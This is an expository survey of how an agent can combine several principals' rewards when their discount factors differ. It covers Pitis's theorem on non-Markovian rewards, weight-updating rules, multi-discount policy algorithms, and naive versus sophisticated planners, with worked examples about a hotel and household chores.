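In Pitis's example, an agent can play or work at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 to a principal whose discount factor is 0.5. Working gives a reward of 0.3 to a second principal, whose discount factor is 0.9. The agent adds the two principals' values.

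| Plan | Impatient principal | Patient principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. A second step of play would add 0.25 for the impatient principal but subtract 0.27 for the patient one.

Now suppose the agent makes a new plan at every step. After playing once, it faces the same two actions with the same values, so it again finds that one step of play followed by work is worth 3.20. It therefore plays again, and keeps playing forever. Playing forever is worth only 1.00, a third of what the agent would have achieved by working from the start.

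A Markovian reward cannot make the agent follow the best plan, which is to play once and then work. There is only one state, so the designer can choose only two numbers, one for playing and one for working. If the first is larger, the agent always plays, and if the second is larger, it always works. If they are equal, every plan is optimal, so the agent has no reason to choose the best one.

### The axioms

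A designer might hope to avoid this problem by combining the principals' rewards in some way other than addition, so Pitis starts from conditions that any method of combination should meet.

- Expected utility: each principal, and the agent, ranks uncertain prospects by the expected value of some utility.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks the ways of continuing after its next action in the same order before and after taking that action.
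- Pareto indifference: the agent respects unanimous indifference among the principals.
- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any rewards and discount factors that the principals may have.
- Sensitivity: every principal's preferences make some difference to the agent's.

The principals' preferences are Markovian, which means that each principal's ranking of possible futures depends only on the current state. Theorem 4 shows that the agent's preferences cannot also be Markovian if the principals' discount factors differ.

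The proof combines two results about how preferences can be represented. The first explains where rewards and discount factors come from. Suppose an agent takes action a, after which some continuation x follows. Before acting, the agent ranks continuations by a utility U(a, x), and afterwards by a utility V(x). Dynamic consistency requires these two rankings to agree, even when the continuations are uncertain. Two expected-utility functions that rank all uncertain prospects alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, so

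U(a, x) = r + gV(x).

This has the form of the equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman used to solve decision problems one step at a time. The reward r is the shift in the zero point, and the discount factor g is the change of unit. On this argument, g can vary with the state or the action, and a further assumption is needed to guarantee that it is below 1.

The second result is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the principals and the agent all maximise expected utility, and the agent satisfies Pareto indifference, then the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, apart from an added constant:

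V(x) = w₁V₁(x) + w₂V₂(x) + … + wₙVₙ(x).

Under Pareto indifference, the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever every principal is, so the agent's utility is a function of the principals' utilities. That function has to be linear because the agent and the principals all value a coin toss between two prospects at the average of the two prospects' values.

### Why the discount factors must match

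Theorem 4 follows from calculating the value of the same prospect in two ways. Principal i values action a followed by continuation x at rᵢ + δᵢVᵢ(x). By Harsanyi's result, the agent's value is the weighted sum of these amounts. By the Bellman form, it is also r plus g times the weighted sum of the Vᵢ(x). Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives

w₁(δ₁ − g)V₁(x) + … + wₙ(δₙ − g)Vₙ(x) = r − w₁r₁ − … − wₙrₙ.

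The right side does not depend on x, so the left side cannot either. Because the domain is unrestricted, the principals may have preferences for which some change in the continuation benefits one of them and leaves the others equally well off. The left side then stays constant only if every coefficient wᵢ(δᵢ − g) is zero. Sensitivity rules out a weight of zero, so every principal's discount factor must equal g.

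In the example, the agent plans ahead to work at step 1, because it values working at 0.27 and playing at 0.25. If its weights are still equal when that step arrives, it prefers to play, because it now values playing at 0.5 and working at 0.3. Multiplying both of these new values by a discount factor g cannot reverse their order, so no g makes the two comparisons agree.

Each axiom rules out a different way to avoid a history-dependent reward. Without sensitivity, the agent could follow one principal and ignore the other. Without dynamic consistency, it could keep equal weights and put off work forever. Expected utility and Pareto indifference force the agent to use a weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

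### Updating the weights

Theorem 5 keeps all five axioms and drops only the requirement that the agent's preferences be Markovian. The agent updates its weights by the same rule as Millner and Heal's consistent planner, multiplying each by that principal's discount factor after every step. Its value for action a and continuation x is the weighted sum of the current rewards plus w₁δ₁V₁(x) + … + wₙδₙVₙ(x). This equals the weighted sum of the principals' own valuations, whatever their discount factors.

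To use the rule, a designer can add one number per principal to the agent's state. The number yᵢ starts at principal i's welfare weight, and the agent multiplies it by δᵢ after every step. The agent's reward is

y₁r₁ + y₂r₂ + … + yₙrₙ,

and the agent maximises the plain sum of these rewards, because the extra numbers already include the discounting. If both numbers start at 1, the example works out as follows.

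| Step | Impatient principal's number | Patient principal's number | Reward for playing | Reward for working | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Play |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.270 | Work |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.016 | 0.177 | Work |

The agent plays once and works from then on, and its rewards add up to 3.20. It can replan at every step and still choose the same actions, as long as it keeps the two numbers.

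The reward is Markovian again in the expanded state, because it depends only on the current action and a state that now includes the extra numbers. Despite the theorem, a designer can therefore still train the agent by applying standard methods to this larger state.

The designer could give the agent any discount factor g and multiply yᵢ by δᵢ/g at each step instead of by δᵢ. A reward t steps away would still carry the weight gᵗ(δᵢ/g)ᵗ = δᵢᵗ. The designer could also rescale the yᵢ after each step so that they add up to 1. The agent's discount factor would then be the weighted average of its principals' factors, which is 0.70 at the first step and 0.76 at the second, and approaches 0.90. All these versions make the same choices, so an observer who knows only the agent's discount factor knows very little about how patient it is.

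### When a clock is enough

If each principal's discount factor is constant, the only history the agent has to remember is how many steps it has taken. After t steps, principal i's weight is wᵢδᵢᵗ, regardless of what the agent did or what happened to it, so a single step counter is enough for any number of principals.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) confirms this for agents that maximise the sum of their principals' discounted rewards. There is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken, and that doesn't randomise. The paper also shows that the agent may still need to track the number of steps when its principals have identical rewards. In its example, two people jointly own a hotel and earn the same amount as each other every year, but one has a discount factor of two thirds and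 the other one third. The best policy is to run the hotel as it is for exactly two years and then expand it. The hotel's state doesn't change during those two years, so the agent has to track how much time has passed to know when to expand.

If discount factors vary by state or action, the extra numbers carry information that a count of steps does not. Such variation is plausible because, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes, a discount factor can also represent an unknown end to a process. Suppose an agent can reach the same place in one step by two routes. On the first, both principals have a factor of 0.9. On the second, one principal's stake in the outcome has a 50% chance of ending, and the agent cannot observe whether it does, so that principal's factor is 0.45 while the other's is still 0.9. An agent that started with equal weights should keep them equal on the first route, but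 on the second it should end up giving the other principal twice as much weight. The place and the step count are the same either way, so the agent needs to remember something about its route. One number per principal is enough, so it does not need a full record of its path.

### Which parts are new

Economists had already published most of the underlying ideas. Zuber's theorem in *The aggregation of preferences*, that stationarity requires equal discount rates, covered choices under both certainty and uncertainty. Theorem 4 requires Markovian preferences where the economic theorems require time invariance. An agent with Markovian preferences ranks futures the same way every time it is in a given state. If it is also dynamically consistent, its preferences are stationary, and unequal discount factors then cause the same conflict as in the economic theorems.

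Pitis's theorem is closer to Zuber's than to Jackson and Yariv's. It excludes dictators by assumption and lets the principals' rewards differ in any way, so the values V₁, …, Vₙ can vary independently, much as they do when each member has a private stream. This makes the algebra much shorter than in Jackson and Yariv's proof.

Pitis's contribution is mostly the setting and the construction. The theorem covers states that change in response to the agent's actions, and discount factors that depend on the state and action. Pitis derives the discounted sum from dynamic consistency instead of assuming it. Economists had no reason to ask what a designer should write into a reward function. The expanded state is a practical answer to that question.

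A confusion from economics also appears in work on artificial agents. Skalse and Abate repeat the standard result that only exponential discounting is "temporally consistent". But they formally define this as stationarity, so the result does not rule out a consistent agent with some other discount function.

The theorem also helps show where the reward hypothesis applies. This older claim holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising a total of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that a suitable Markovian reward exists for every goal that satisfies certain axioms of rationality. This is consistent with Theorem 4, since each principal's goal may satisfy such axioms while their combination does not. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) also examines tasks with several objectives that no Markovian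 reward can express, even with a fixed discount rate.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Even equally patient principals may prefer an agent whose weights shift if they disagree about what will happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its color, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

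If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each person expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy. A robot with fixed weights cannot follow that policy, because the color has no effect on anybody's utility. Such a robot gives Alice everything if her weight is above two thirds, gives Bob everything if it is below one third, and halves the cake in between. At each threshold, the robot is indifferent between two of these divisions and could let the color decide, but Critch and Russell check that one person would still expect less than 27.

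Their main theorem states that a policy is efficient, as the principals judge it before the agent starts, exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the principals' utilities in which the weights change with the evidence. The agent in effect settles a bet between the principals by multiplying each one's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the agent observed. If the cake is red, weights that started equal become 90 percent for Alice and 10 percent for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, compared with 20 for cutting it in half.

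Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built an agent of this kind and placed it on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. In the first run, the ice was never slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but each successful move raised the first principal's weight relative to the second's by a quarter. After eight moves, that relative weight had risen about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In the second run, the agent's first move slipped, which the first principal had considered impossible, so that principal's weight immediately dropped to zero.

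Desai and colleagues also estimated what result the losing principal would expect at each point in the journey, by simulating the rest of it 100 times under that principal's beliefs. In the first run, the second principal kept expecting a good result until the agent turned, and then its expectation fell sharply. Such a principal may be tempted to end the cooperation. An impatient principal's weight in the agent's decisions falls on a schedule that everybody knows from the start, which makes the loss less of a surprise but does not remove the temptation.

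Critch and Russell's utility functions apply to the whole sequence of states and need not treat every date alike, so the principals can have different discount factors. Over a finite horizon, their theorem therefore covers both reasons for changing the weights, which are differences in discounting and differences in beliefs. The agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor and by the probability the principal gave to the latest observation. Markets shift wealth between traders in the same way in Blume and Easley's model. Because the weights depend on what the agent has observed, it can't calculate them from elapsed time alone, even when the discount factors are constant.

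It is less clear that an agent should settle such bets. The agreement between Alice and Bob is another case of spurious unanimity, since at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. Disagreement about facts may also shrink if the principals talk to each other first. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that they already know one another's beliefs and still disagree.

### A single correct discount factor

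One could reject the unrestricted domain instead. If Ramsey was right that impatience is indefensible, an agent need not reproduce its principals' impatience. It could apply one discount factor to all their rewards, and the conflict would disappear.

In the example, once both rewards have the same discount factor, playing is worth 0.5 and working 0.3 at every step, so the agent always plays. This happens whatever the common factor is, even if it is 0.99, because the only reason for working was that one principal cares more about the future than the other. A designer who wants the agent to work would have to give the patient principal a higher welfare weight, and the agent would then never play.

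*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) argues that a discount factor is always a choice made by the designer or user, never a fact about the decision process, and that whoever chooses it can seldom foresee how it will affect the agent's behavior. The paper proposes training an agent on a range of discount factors at once and showing the user the resulting policies. This would be a sensible way for one person to choose a factor. But if a designer first added up the two rewards in the example, the method would show the user only one policy, which is to play forever. It would never show the compromise of playing once, because no single discount factor produces it.

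### Restarts and claims from the past

An agent that updates its weights forever has the same drawbacks as Millner and Heal's planner. The most patient principal comes to dominate, and the weights depend on a starting date that may have no moral importance. These problems get worse if the agent outlives the people who set it up. Pitis therefore considers two ways of giving up some consistency to treat later principals more fairly.

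With N-step commitment, the agent makes a plan, follows it for N steps, then restores the original weights and plans again. In the example, it plays for the first step of each N-step block and works for the rest. An agent with correctly updated weights would do the same if someone restarted it every N steps and erased its clock.

Historical discounting is more gradual. The agent takes account of the claims of earlier generations of principals as well as those of the present one, but gives earlier claims less force the older they are. In one simple version, every step brings a new generation whose principals have equal weights. A claim that is k steps old has been reduced k times by the principal's own discount factor, and the agent reduces it k times more by a factor η. Principal i's total weight after t steps is then proportional to

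1 + ηδᵢ + η²δᵢ² + … + ηᵗδᵢᵗ.

If η is 0, only the current generation counts and the agent resets its weights at every step. A higher η gives older plans more influence. The table compares these rules in the example. The values are those of the first generation, which gives both principals equal weight.

| Rule | What the agent does | Value to the first generation | Impatient principal's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
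| Update the weights forever | Plays once, then works | 3.20 | Falls towards 0% |
| Commit for 10 steps at a time | Plays one step in ten | 3.04 | Falls from 50% to 0.5% in each block |
| Commit for 2 steps at a time | Plays every other step | 2.09 | Alternates between 50% and 36% |
| Historical discounting, η = 0.9 | Plays three times, then works | 3.06 | Falls towards 26% |
| Historical discounting, η = 0.5 | Always plays | 1.00 | Falls towards 42% |
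| Reset at every step | Always plays | 1.00 | Stays at 50% |

With η at 0.9, the agent twice drops a plan to start working at the next step, then starts and never stops. The first generation loses 0.14 compared with the consistent rule, and the impatient principal permanently keeps about a quarter of the weight. If η is two thirds or less, the agent never starts work. Giving the past modest weight is therefore not enough to stop the procrastination in this example, though the threshold would differ with other rewards.

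The consistent rule necessarily does best in the value column because it maximises that value. A later generation with equal weights would compare the rules differently, and would want one more step of play before work begins, just as the first generation did. The figures measure how much value the first generation loses through fairness to later ones, but they do not establish how much it should be willing to give up.

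N-step commitment is also partly arbitrary, because a principal's influence depends on how recently the agent restored the weights. Anyone who can make the agent restore them sooner can change its decision. Historical discounting avoids sudden jumps, but the designer still has to choose η, and none of the five axioms determines its value.

### Rewards that record who has benefited

Later researchers have taken up the theorem without disputing its algebra. Bahmani and colleagues say that Pitis considers several discount factors within one agent, whereas they consider several principals. The mathematics is the same for objectives and people, so the two works seem to differ mainly in the question they address. Pitis asks which ways of combining preferences are acceptable, while Bahmani and colleagues take the sum of discounted rewards as given and ask how hard it is to find the best policy.

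Klassen and colleagues cite Pitis's argument as one of several reasons for an agent to use non-Markovian rewards. They are more interested in whether an agent treats its principals fairly over time, which often requires a fuller memory than a count of steps. In their example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of restaurant. Its score is the product of these counts, so it does badly if anyone misses out entirely. The assistant therefore needs to know which restaurants the group has visited, as well as how many dinners they have had.

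Pitis's updating rule keeps no comparable record, so designers who think a principal should be compensated for waiting would have to add that compensation to the reward separately, for example with weights like those of Hayashi's inequality-averse planner.

Both approaches also require the agent to know what each principal wants and how each discounts the future. The agent may not be able to learn this by watching the group. Skalse and Abate prove that when a decision-maker does not discount exponentially, its behavior does not reveal enough about its rewards to identify the best policy for it. A group that adds up its members' utilities again at every step does not discount exponentially whenever its members share the same rewards but differ in patience. A designer would do better to ask each principal separately.

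## Computing the best policy for principals with different discount factors

A designer who has decided to maximise the sum of the principals' discounted rewards must still find the policy that does so. Researchers first studied this problem for businesses whose costs and revenues change at different speeds. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz mention production costs that fall as workers learn and computer components that get cheaper every year, each of which needs its own discount factor.

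Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, proved that for such sums, a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, may fall well short of the best total even if it is randomized. They also proved that when there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy becomes stationary after a certain date.

### When to expand the hotel

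The jointly owned hotel from the previous section illustrates both results. In the version by Bahmani and colleagues, each owner earns 3 million dollars a year from the hotel as it is. In the year they expand it, each pays 1 million and earns nothing, and each earns 6 million a year after that. The patient owner's yearly discount factor is two thirds, and the impatient owner's is one third. The table gives the value of each plan in millions of dollars.

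| Years before expanding | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The patient owner wants to expand at once, and the impatient owner never wants to expand. Waiting a second year gives the impatient owner 0.56 more and the patient owner 0.44 less. Waiting a third year would give the impatient owner only 0.19 more and the patient owner 0.30 less, so the best policy is to wait two years.

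Under a stationary policy that does not randomise, the agent must expand at once or never, so the most it can achieve is 13.50. Expanding with probability 1/4 each year is slightly better, with an expected total of 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues assign the probability of 1/4 to leaving the hotel as it is, but that would give only 13.25.) The best probability of expanding is about 1/5, which still falls more than 0.4 short of the best plan.

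An agent that replans every year with equal weights keeps putting off the expansion, like Pitis's agent that never starts work. The owners get 13.50, less than they get from an agent that leaves the decision to chance.

Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, found the same order when one reward is discounted and the other is a long-run average. Stationary policies that randomize can do better than those that don't, and policies that change over time can do better still. But Feinberg and Shwartz point out that this kind of mixture may have no best policy. Suppose the patient owner cared only about average yearly income in the long run. Delaying expansion by another year would leave that average unchanged and slightly benefit the other owner, so whatever date the agent chose, a later one would be better. But if the expansion never happened, the patient owner's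 average would fall from 6 million to 3 million.

### Why the policy becomes fixed

Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, sets out the argument behind Feinberg and Shwartz's second result. Number the principals from the most patient to the least, with discount factors δ₁ > δ₂ > … > δₙ. Some actions are not optimal for principal 1. Let ε be the smallest loss that any of them causes this principal. Let Bᵢ be the largest possible difference between principal i's best and worst values from any state, which limits how much that principal could gain from such an action. After t steps, the loss counts for at least εδ₁ᵗ and the others' gains for at most the sum of the terms Bᵢδᵢᵗ. Dividing by δ₁ᵗ shows that the action cannot pay once

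ε > B₂(δ₂/δ₁)ᵗ + … + Bₙ(δₙ/δ₁)ᵗ.

Every ratio on the right is below 1, so the inequality holds from some step onward. For the hotel, another year of waiting costs the patient owner two thirds of a million, and the impatient owner's best and worst values differ by 2.5 million. The ratio of their discount factors is one half, so the inequality becomes 2/3 > 2.5 × (1/2)ᵗ, which first holds at t = 2. If the hotel has not been expanded by year 2, the agent must expand it then.

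From then on, the agent takes only actions that are optimal for the most patient principal. If several actions are optimal, that principal gets the same total from each and no longer affects the choice among them. The same argument then applies to the second most patient principal, and so on. For example, if the owners could add either a pool or a restaurant and the patient owner would earn the same from both, the impatient owner's preference would eventually determine the choice.

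Near ties can greatly delay when the policy becomes fixed. The patient owner prefers expanding to never expanding only if their discount factor is above 4/7, or about 0.571. The agent should wait four years if the factor is 0.6, eight if it is 0.575, and twelve if it is 0.572. If the factor is exactly 4/7, the patient owner is indifferent, and the impatient owner breaks the tie in favor of never expanding. Carmon notes that slightly lowering the highest discount factor to remove a tie therefore doesn't save work, because the smaller the change, the longer the policy takes to become fixed.

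Small errors in measuring patience can therefore change the expansion date a lot, but they have little effect on the owners' combined total. With a discount factor of 0.572, expanding after twelve years instead of never is worth about 7 dollars to the two owners together.

The most patient principal may not prevail if the principals do not discount exponentially. In a counterexample by Carmon, the first principal's discount function is the average of 0.75ᵗ and 0.25ᵗ. This principal earns 6 at every step if the agent stays where it is. If the agent moves, the principal earns nothing at that step and 8 at every later one. The two options are equally good at a factor of 0.75, so the preference for staying comes entirely from the 0.25ᵗ part. A second principal has a factor of 0.25 and earns 100 at every step after a move. The first principal cares far more than the second about the distant future,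 but as the move is delayed, the first's loss from it shrinks as fast as the second's gain. The gain therefore outweighs the loss however late the choice comes, and the agent should move.

The argument also requires that some principal be the most patient. In a population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, no principal is the most patient, so the policy may never become fixed.

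### The algorithm

Feinberg and Shwartz's 1994 paper already includes an algorithm. Bahmani and colleagues' method follows the same broad plan, though they do not cite that paper. They mainly add a simple test for when to stop and an analysis of how much computation the problem needs. The method has four steps.

1. Find the long-run policy. Solve the problem for the most patient principal alone, discard every action that is not optimal for that principal, and repeat with the next most patient one. For the hotel, the long-run policy is to expand, which is worth 11 to the patient owner and 2 to the impatient one.
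2. Measure deviations. For each other action, calculate what each principal would gain or lose if the agent took it once and then returned to the long-run policy. Leaving the hotel as it is for a year costs the patient owner 2/3 and gains the impatient owner 5/3.
3. Find out when deviations stop paying. In each later year, the patient owner's loss shrinks by a third and the impatient owner's gain by two thirds. The net gain from a year's delay is 1 in year 0, 1/9 in year 1 and −1/9 in year 2.
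4. Work backward from that date, choosing the best action for every combination of state and date. The agent should delay in years 0 and 1, which adds 1 + 1/9 to the long-run policy's total of 13 and gives 14.11.

The third step is more complicated with three or more principals, because a deviation that is not worthwhile now may be worthwhile later. Suppose the discount factors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a deviation is worth −1, 5 and −5 to the respective principals. Its net value is −1 at first. One step later, the third principal's loss has shrunk to 0.5, and the net value is −0.9 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 1.1.

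The algorithm therefore adds up the gains and losses in order of patience and checks every running total, including the final one. In this example the totals start at −1, 4 and −1. Three steps later they are −0.73, −0.10 and −0.11. Bahmani and colleagues prove that once all the running totals are zero or negative, they stay that way. This is because losses to patient principals shrink more slowly than the gains to less patient ones that they have to outweigh. The algorithm can stop looking ahead as soon as all the totals are zero or negative for every action in every state.

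### Guaranteeing a principal a minimum

Maximising a sum may leave one principal with less than they would accept. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1995) adds constraints, such as a minimum value for a particular principal. If any policy can meet them, some optimal policy still becomes fixed after a certain step. Before then it may have to randomise, but this adds no more extra actions than there are constraints.

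Suppose the patient owner will not agree to a plan worth less than 10 million. The two-year plan gives this owner 9.89 million and the one-year plan gives 10.33 million. The best solution is to wait a year, then expand with probability 1/4 and otherwise wait another year before expanding. The patient owner then expects exactly 10 million, and the total falls only from 14.11 million to 14.08 million. With this one constraint, the agent randomises once, between two actions.

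### How much computation the problem needs

Bahmani and colleagues prove that if the discount factors are reasonably far apart, their method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Factors rounded to three decimal places always meet this condition. When it holds, deciding whether the best total reaches a given level is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, as it already is with one principal.

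When two discount factors are very close, the algorithm may have to look extremely far ahead. In the paper's example, the agent eventually has to choose between staying in one place, which slightly benefits the more patient principal, and moving on, which benefits the other much more. It should move if the choice comes early and stay if it comes late. The table shows when staying becomes the better choice.

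| Patient principal's factor | Impatient principal's factor | Steps until staying is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5263 | 0.5238 | 761 |
| 0.50251 | 0.50249 | 120,324 |
| 0.5002501 | 0.5002499 | About 16.6 million |

These figures follow from the paper's formula. The paper prints 762 for the first case and 165,953,878 for the last. The second number is ten times too high and seems to be missing a decimal point.

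Such horizons matter only if the exact optimum is required. With discount factors this low, everything the principals receive from step 50 onward is worth less than a trillionth of a unit at the start. Carmon describes a simpler method for such cases that finds the best plan for a limited number of steps and lets the agent do anything afterwards. The loss shrinks exponentially as the number of planned steps grows.

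A designer might prefer a stationary policy because it is simpler, but the best stationary policy is harder to find. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with two principals who receive identical rewards. No known algorithm therefore solves every case in polynomial time.

The proof translates logical puzzles into decisions about routes. Chance puts the agent on a short or a long route, and the agent picks one of several places to go. There it must either lose 1 and then gain 1 at every later step, or gain 1 and then lose 1 at every later step. The principals have discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4. Together they slightly prefer the early gain if the agent arrives by a short route and the early loss if it arrives by a long one, because the more patient principal's interests count for relatively more at later steps.

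An agent that knows the date can make the better choice each time, but under a stationary policy it must make the same choice at a given place no matter when it arrives. It must therefore choose short and long routes that lead to different places. Doing this for all the routes at once amounts to solving the puzzle.

Bahmani and colleagues also timed their algorithm on randomly generated problems on an ordinary desktop computer. With two principals, the running time grew in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000. With 30 states, the algorithm took about 0.3 seconds when one principal's discount factor was 1.32 times the other's and 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other's. The algorithm also handled problems with 101 principals. In the largest problems, with up to 100,000 states, it spent most of its time on the first step, solving ordinary problems with one principal each.

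### Learning the policy from experience

These methods assume that the designer knows how the agent's actions affect the world. An agent often has to learn this by trial and error, and standard learning methods assume a single constant discount factor.

If all principals receive the same rewards, as the hotel's owners do, the agent can use a single discount factor that changes with the date. The owners' factor is 0.5 for the first year, 0.556 for the second and 0.6 for the third, and it approaches two thirds. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) adapts Q-learning to such factors. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, and the adapted version keeps separate estimates for each date. In a simulated grid world, the adapted methods found the best routes and ordinary Q-learning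 did not. The grid world also changed over time, so the test does not isolate the effect of discounting.

When the principals' rewards differ, a changing discount factor is not enough. The agent can learn a separate forecast for each discount factor and combine the forecasts when it chooses an action. *Decoupling Time and Risk* uses this approach to approximate hyperbolic discounting with a mixture of exponential discount functions. An earlier method, which William Fedus and colleagues published in 2019, keeps each forecast's weight fixed, so the agent behaves like one that replans the hotel's expansion every year. The newer method updates the weights as Pitis's consistent agent does. In the hotel example, the patient owner's forecast would have four times the weight of the impatient owner's by year 2.

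The paper compares the two methods on 50 Atari video games. The agent with changing weights did better in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18 percent. It also did considerably better than an agent that also knew the time but did not change its weights, which suggests that the gain comes from consistency and not just from knowing the time. The comparison used only three training runs per game, and it tested one agent's hyperbolic discounting, not principals with different goals.

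Computing a policy can be harder if the agent will return to equal weights at every step and must plan for this. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, look for an equilibrium, meaning a policy that the agent never has reason to depart from for a single step, given that it will follow the policy afterwards. Their algorithm guesses the agent's later behavior, finds the best response, uses that response as the next guess, and repeats. They prove that this process converges if discounting is strong enough. It converged in an example that gave equal weight to discount factors of 0.85 and 0.10.

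In another example, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.01, the algorithm alternates forever between staying in a certain state and leaving it, although an equilibrium exists. The agent receives a penalty of 2 for every step it spends in the state and an extra penalty of 4 for leaving for good. If it expects to leave at the next step, its future penalties total about 3, which is less than the 4 for leaving now, so the best response is to stay. If it expects to keep staying, they total about 51, so the best response is to leave at once.

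## How groups behave when they expect, or fail to expect, their own reversals

A group that returns to its original welfare weights at every date will sometimes drop its plans, and its behaviour depends on whether it expects to do so. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in 1955, and later work, such as *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015), uses three kinds of planner drawn from his analysis.

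- A naive planner makes the plan that looks best now, expects to follow it, and then makes a new plan at the next date.
- A sophisticated planner foresees its later choices and looks for a plan that it will have no reason to abandon.
- A committed planner can bind its later choices to the plan it makes at the start.

The agent that keeps putting off the hotel's expansion is naive, because each year it expects to stop delaying soon.

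### One chore, three households

Constantine and Patience have to clear out a cellar within three days. The job gets harder with each day they wait, so each of them loses 10 units of utility by doing it today, 15 tomorrow or 22.5 on the last day. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, and the household gives the two of them equal weight. The table shows these losses discounted to today.

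| Day of the chore | Cost to Constantine | Cost to Patience | Household average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 9.75 |
| Last day | 5.63 | 14.4 | 10.01 |

A committed household clears out the cellar tomorrow. A naive household plans to do the same, but the next morning it compares a cost of 15 for acting at once with 0.65 × 22.5 = 14.63 for waiting one more day. It waits, and has to do the chore on the last day. A sophisticated household knows today that it would put the chore off tomorrow, so it compares a cost of 10 today with a discounted cost of 10.01 on the last day, and does the chore today.

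Neither member alone would ever choose the middle day. Constantine would leave the chore to the end and Patience would do it immediately. The middle day is a compromise, and a household that resets its weights can reach it only by committing itself. (A household that updates its weights, as Millner and Heal's consistent planner does, would value another day's delay at 15.4 the next morning, and would therefore keep to the plan.)

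Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak gave the sophisticated solution its modern form in a 1968 paper on national saving, which treated each generation as a separate player in a game. One can likewise treat the planner at each date as a player who controls only that date's decision and takes the others' behavior as given. In equilibrium, no planner would gain by changing their own decision. In the chore example, one finds the equilibrium by working backward from the last day.

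*General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) finds an equilibrium by starting from a stopping rule, such as the naive one, and improving it in rounds. In each round, the planner at each date chooses the best response to what later planners would do under the current rule. The naive household's rule is to wait both today and tomorrow. Since tomorrow's planner would wait, today's planner does better to act now, while tomorrow's planner still does best to wait. A second round changes neither choice, so the equilibrium rule is to act today but wait tomorrow.

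Foresight helps the household only a little here, and in other cases it does harm. Suppose Constantine and Patience can take a single reward worth 4.35 units today, 6.6 tomorrow, 10 in two days or 15 in three. Today, the household values these options at 4.35, 4.29, 4.45 and 4.78.

- The committed household waits for the 15.
- The naive household plans to wait and does so for two days, but then prefers 10 at once to 15 a day later. From today's point of view it gets 4.45.
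- The sophisticated household knows that it would take the 10 on the third day. That makes waiting on the second day worth only 6.5, so it would take the 6.6 then. Waiting today is therefore worth 4.29, and it takes the 4.35.

The sophisticated household does worst as judged by its current preferences, because each reversal it foresees is a reason to give in a day earlier. The naive household benefits from mistakenly believing that it will hold out.

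Naive planners can act too early as well as procrastinate. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* gives an example of a smoker who never quits and another of a person who stops too soon. In the second example, the best plan is to stop once a fluctuating reward reaches a threshold, which is 1 when the person makes the plan and rises to 2 after three units of time. Someone who keeps making new plans always faces a threshold of 1, and so stops earlier than they had intended.

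### Committees that cannot bind their successors

*Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018) applies the sophisticated solution to a public asset such as a sovereign wealth fund. In the model, a new committee takes over at every moment and controls only current spending. Each committee has the same mix of opinions about how to discount the future, and knows that its successors will too.

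The result is easiest to derive with logarithmic utility. If all later committees spend a fixed share of the fund each year, 1 percent more money in the fund means 1 percent more spending at every later date. A permanent gain in utility is worth 1/dᵢ to a member with discount rate dᵢ. A committee that adds up its members' utilities should therefore spend until the gain from spending a little more now equals the weighted sum of these later gains. The share it spends each year is

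a = 1/(w₁/d₁ + … + wₙ/dₙ).

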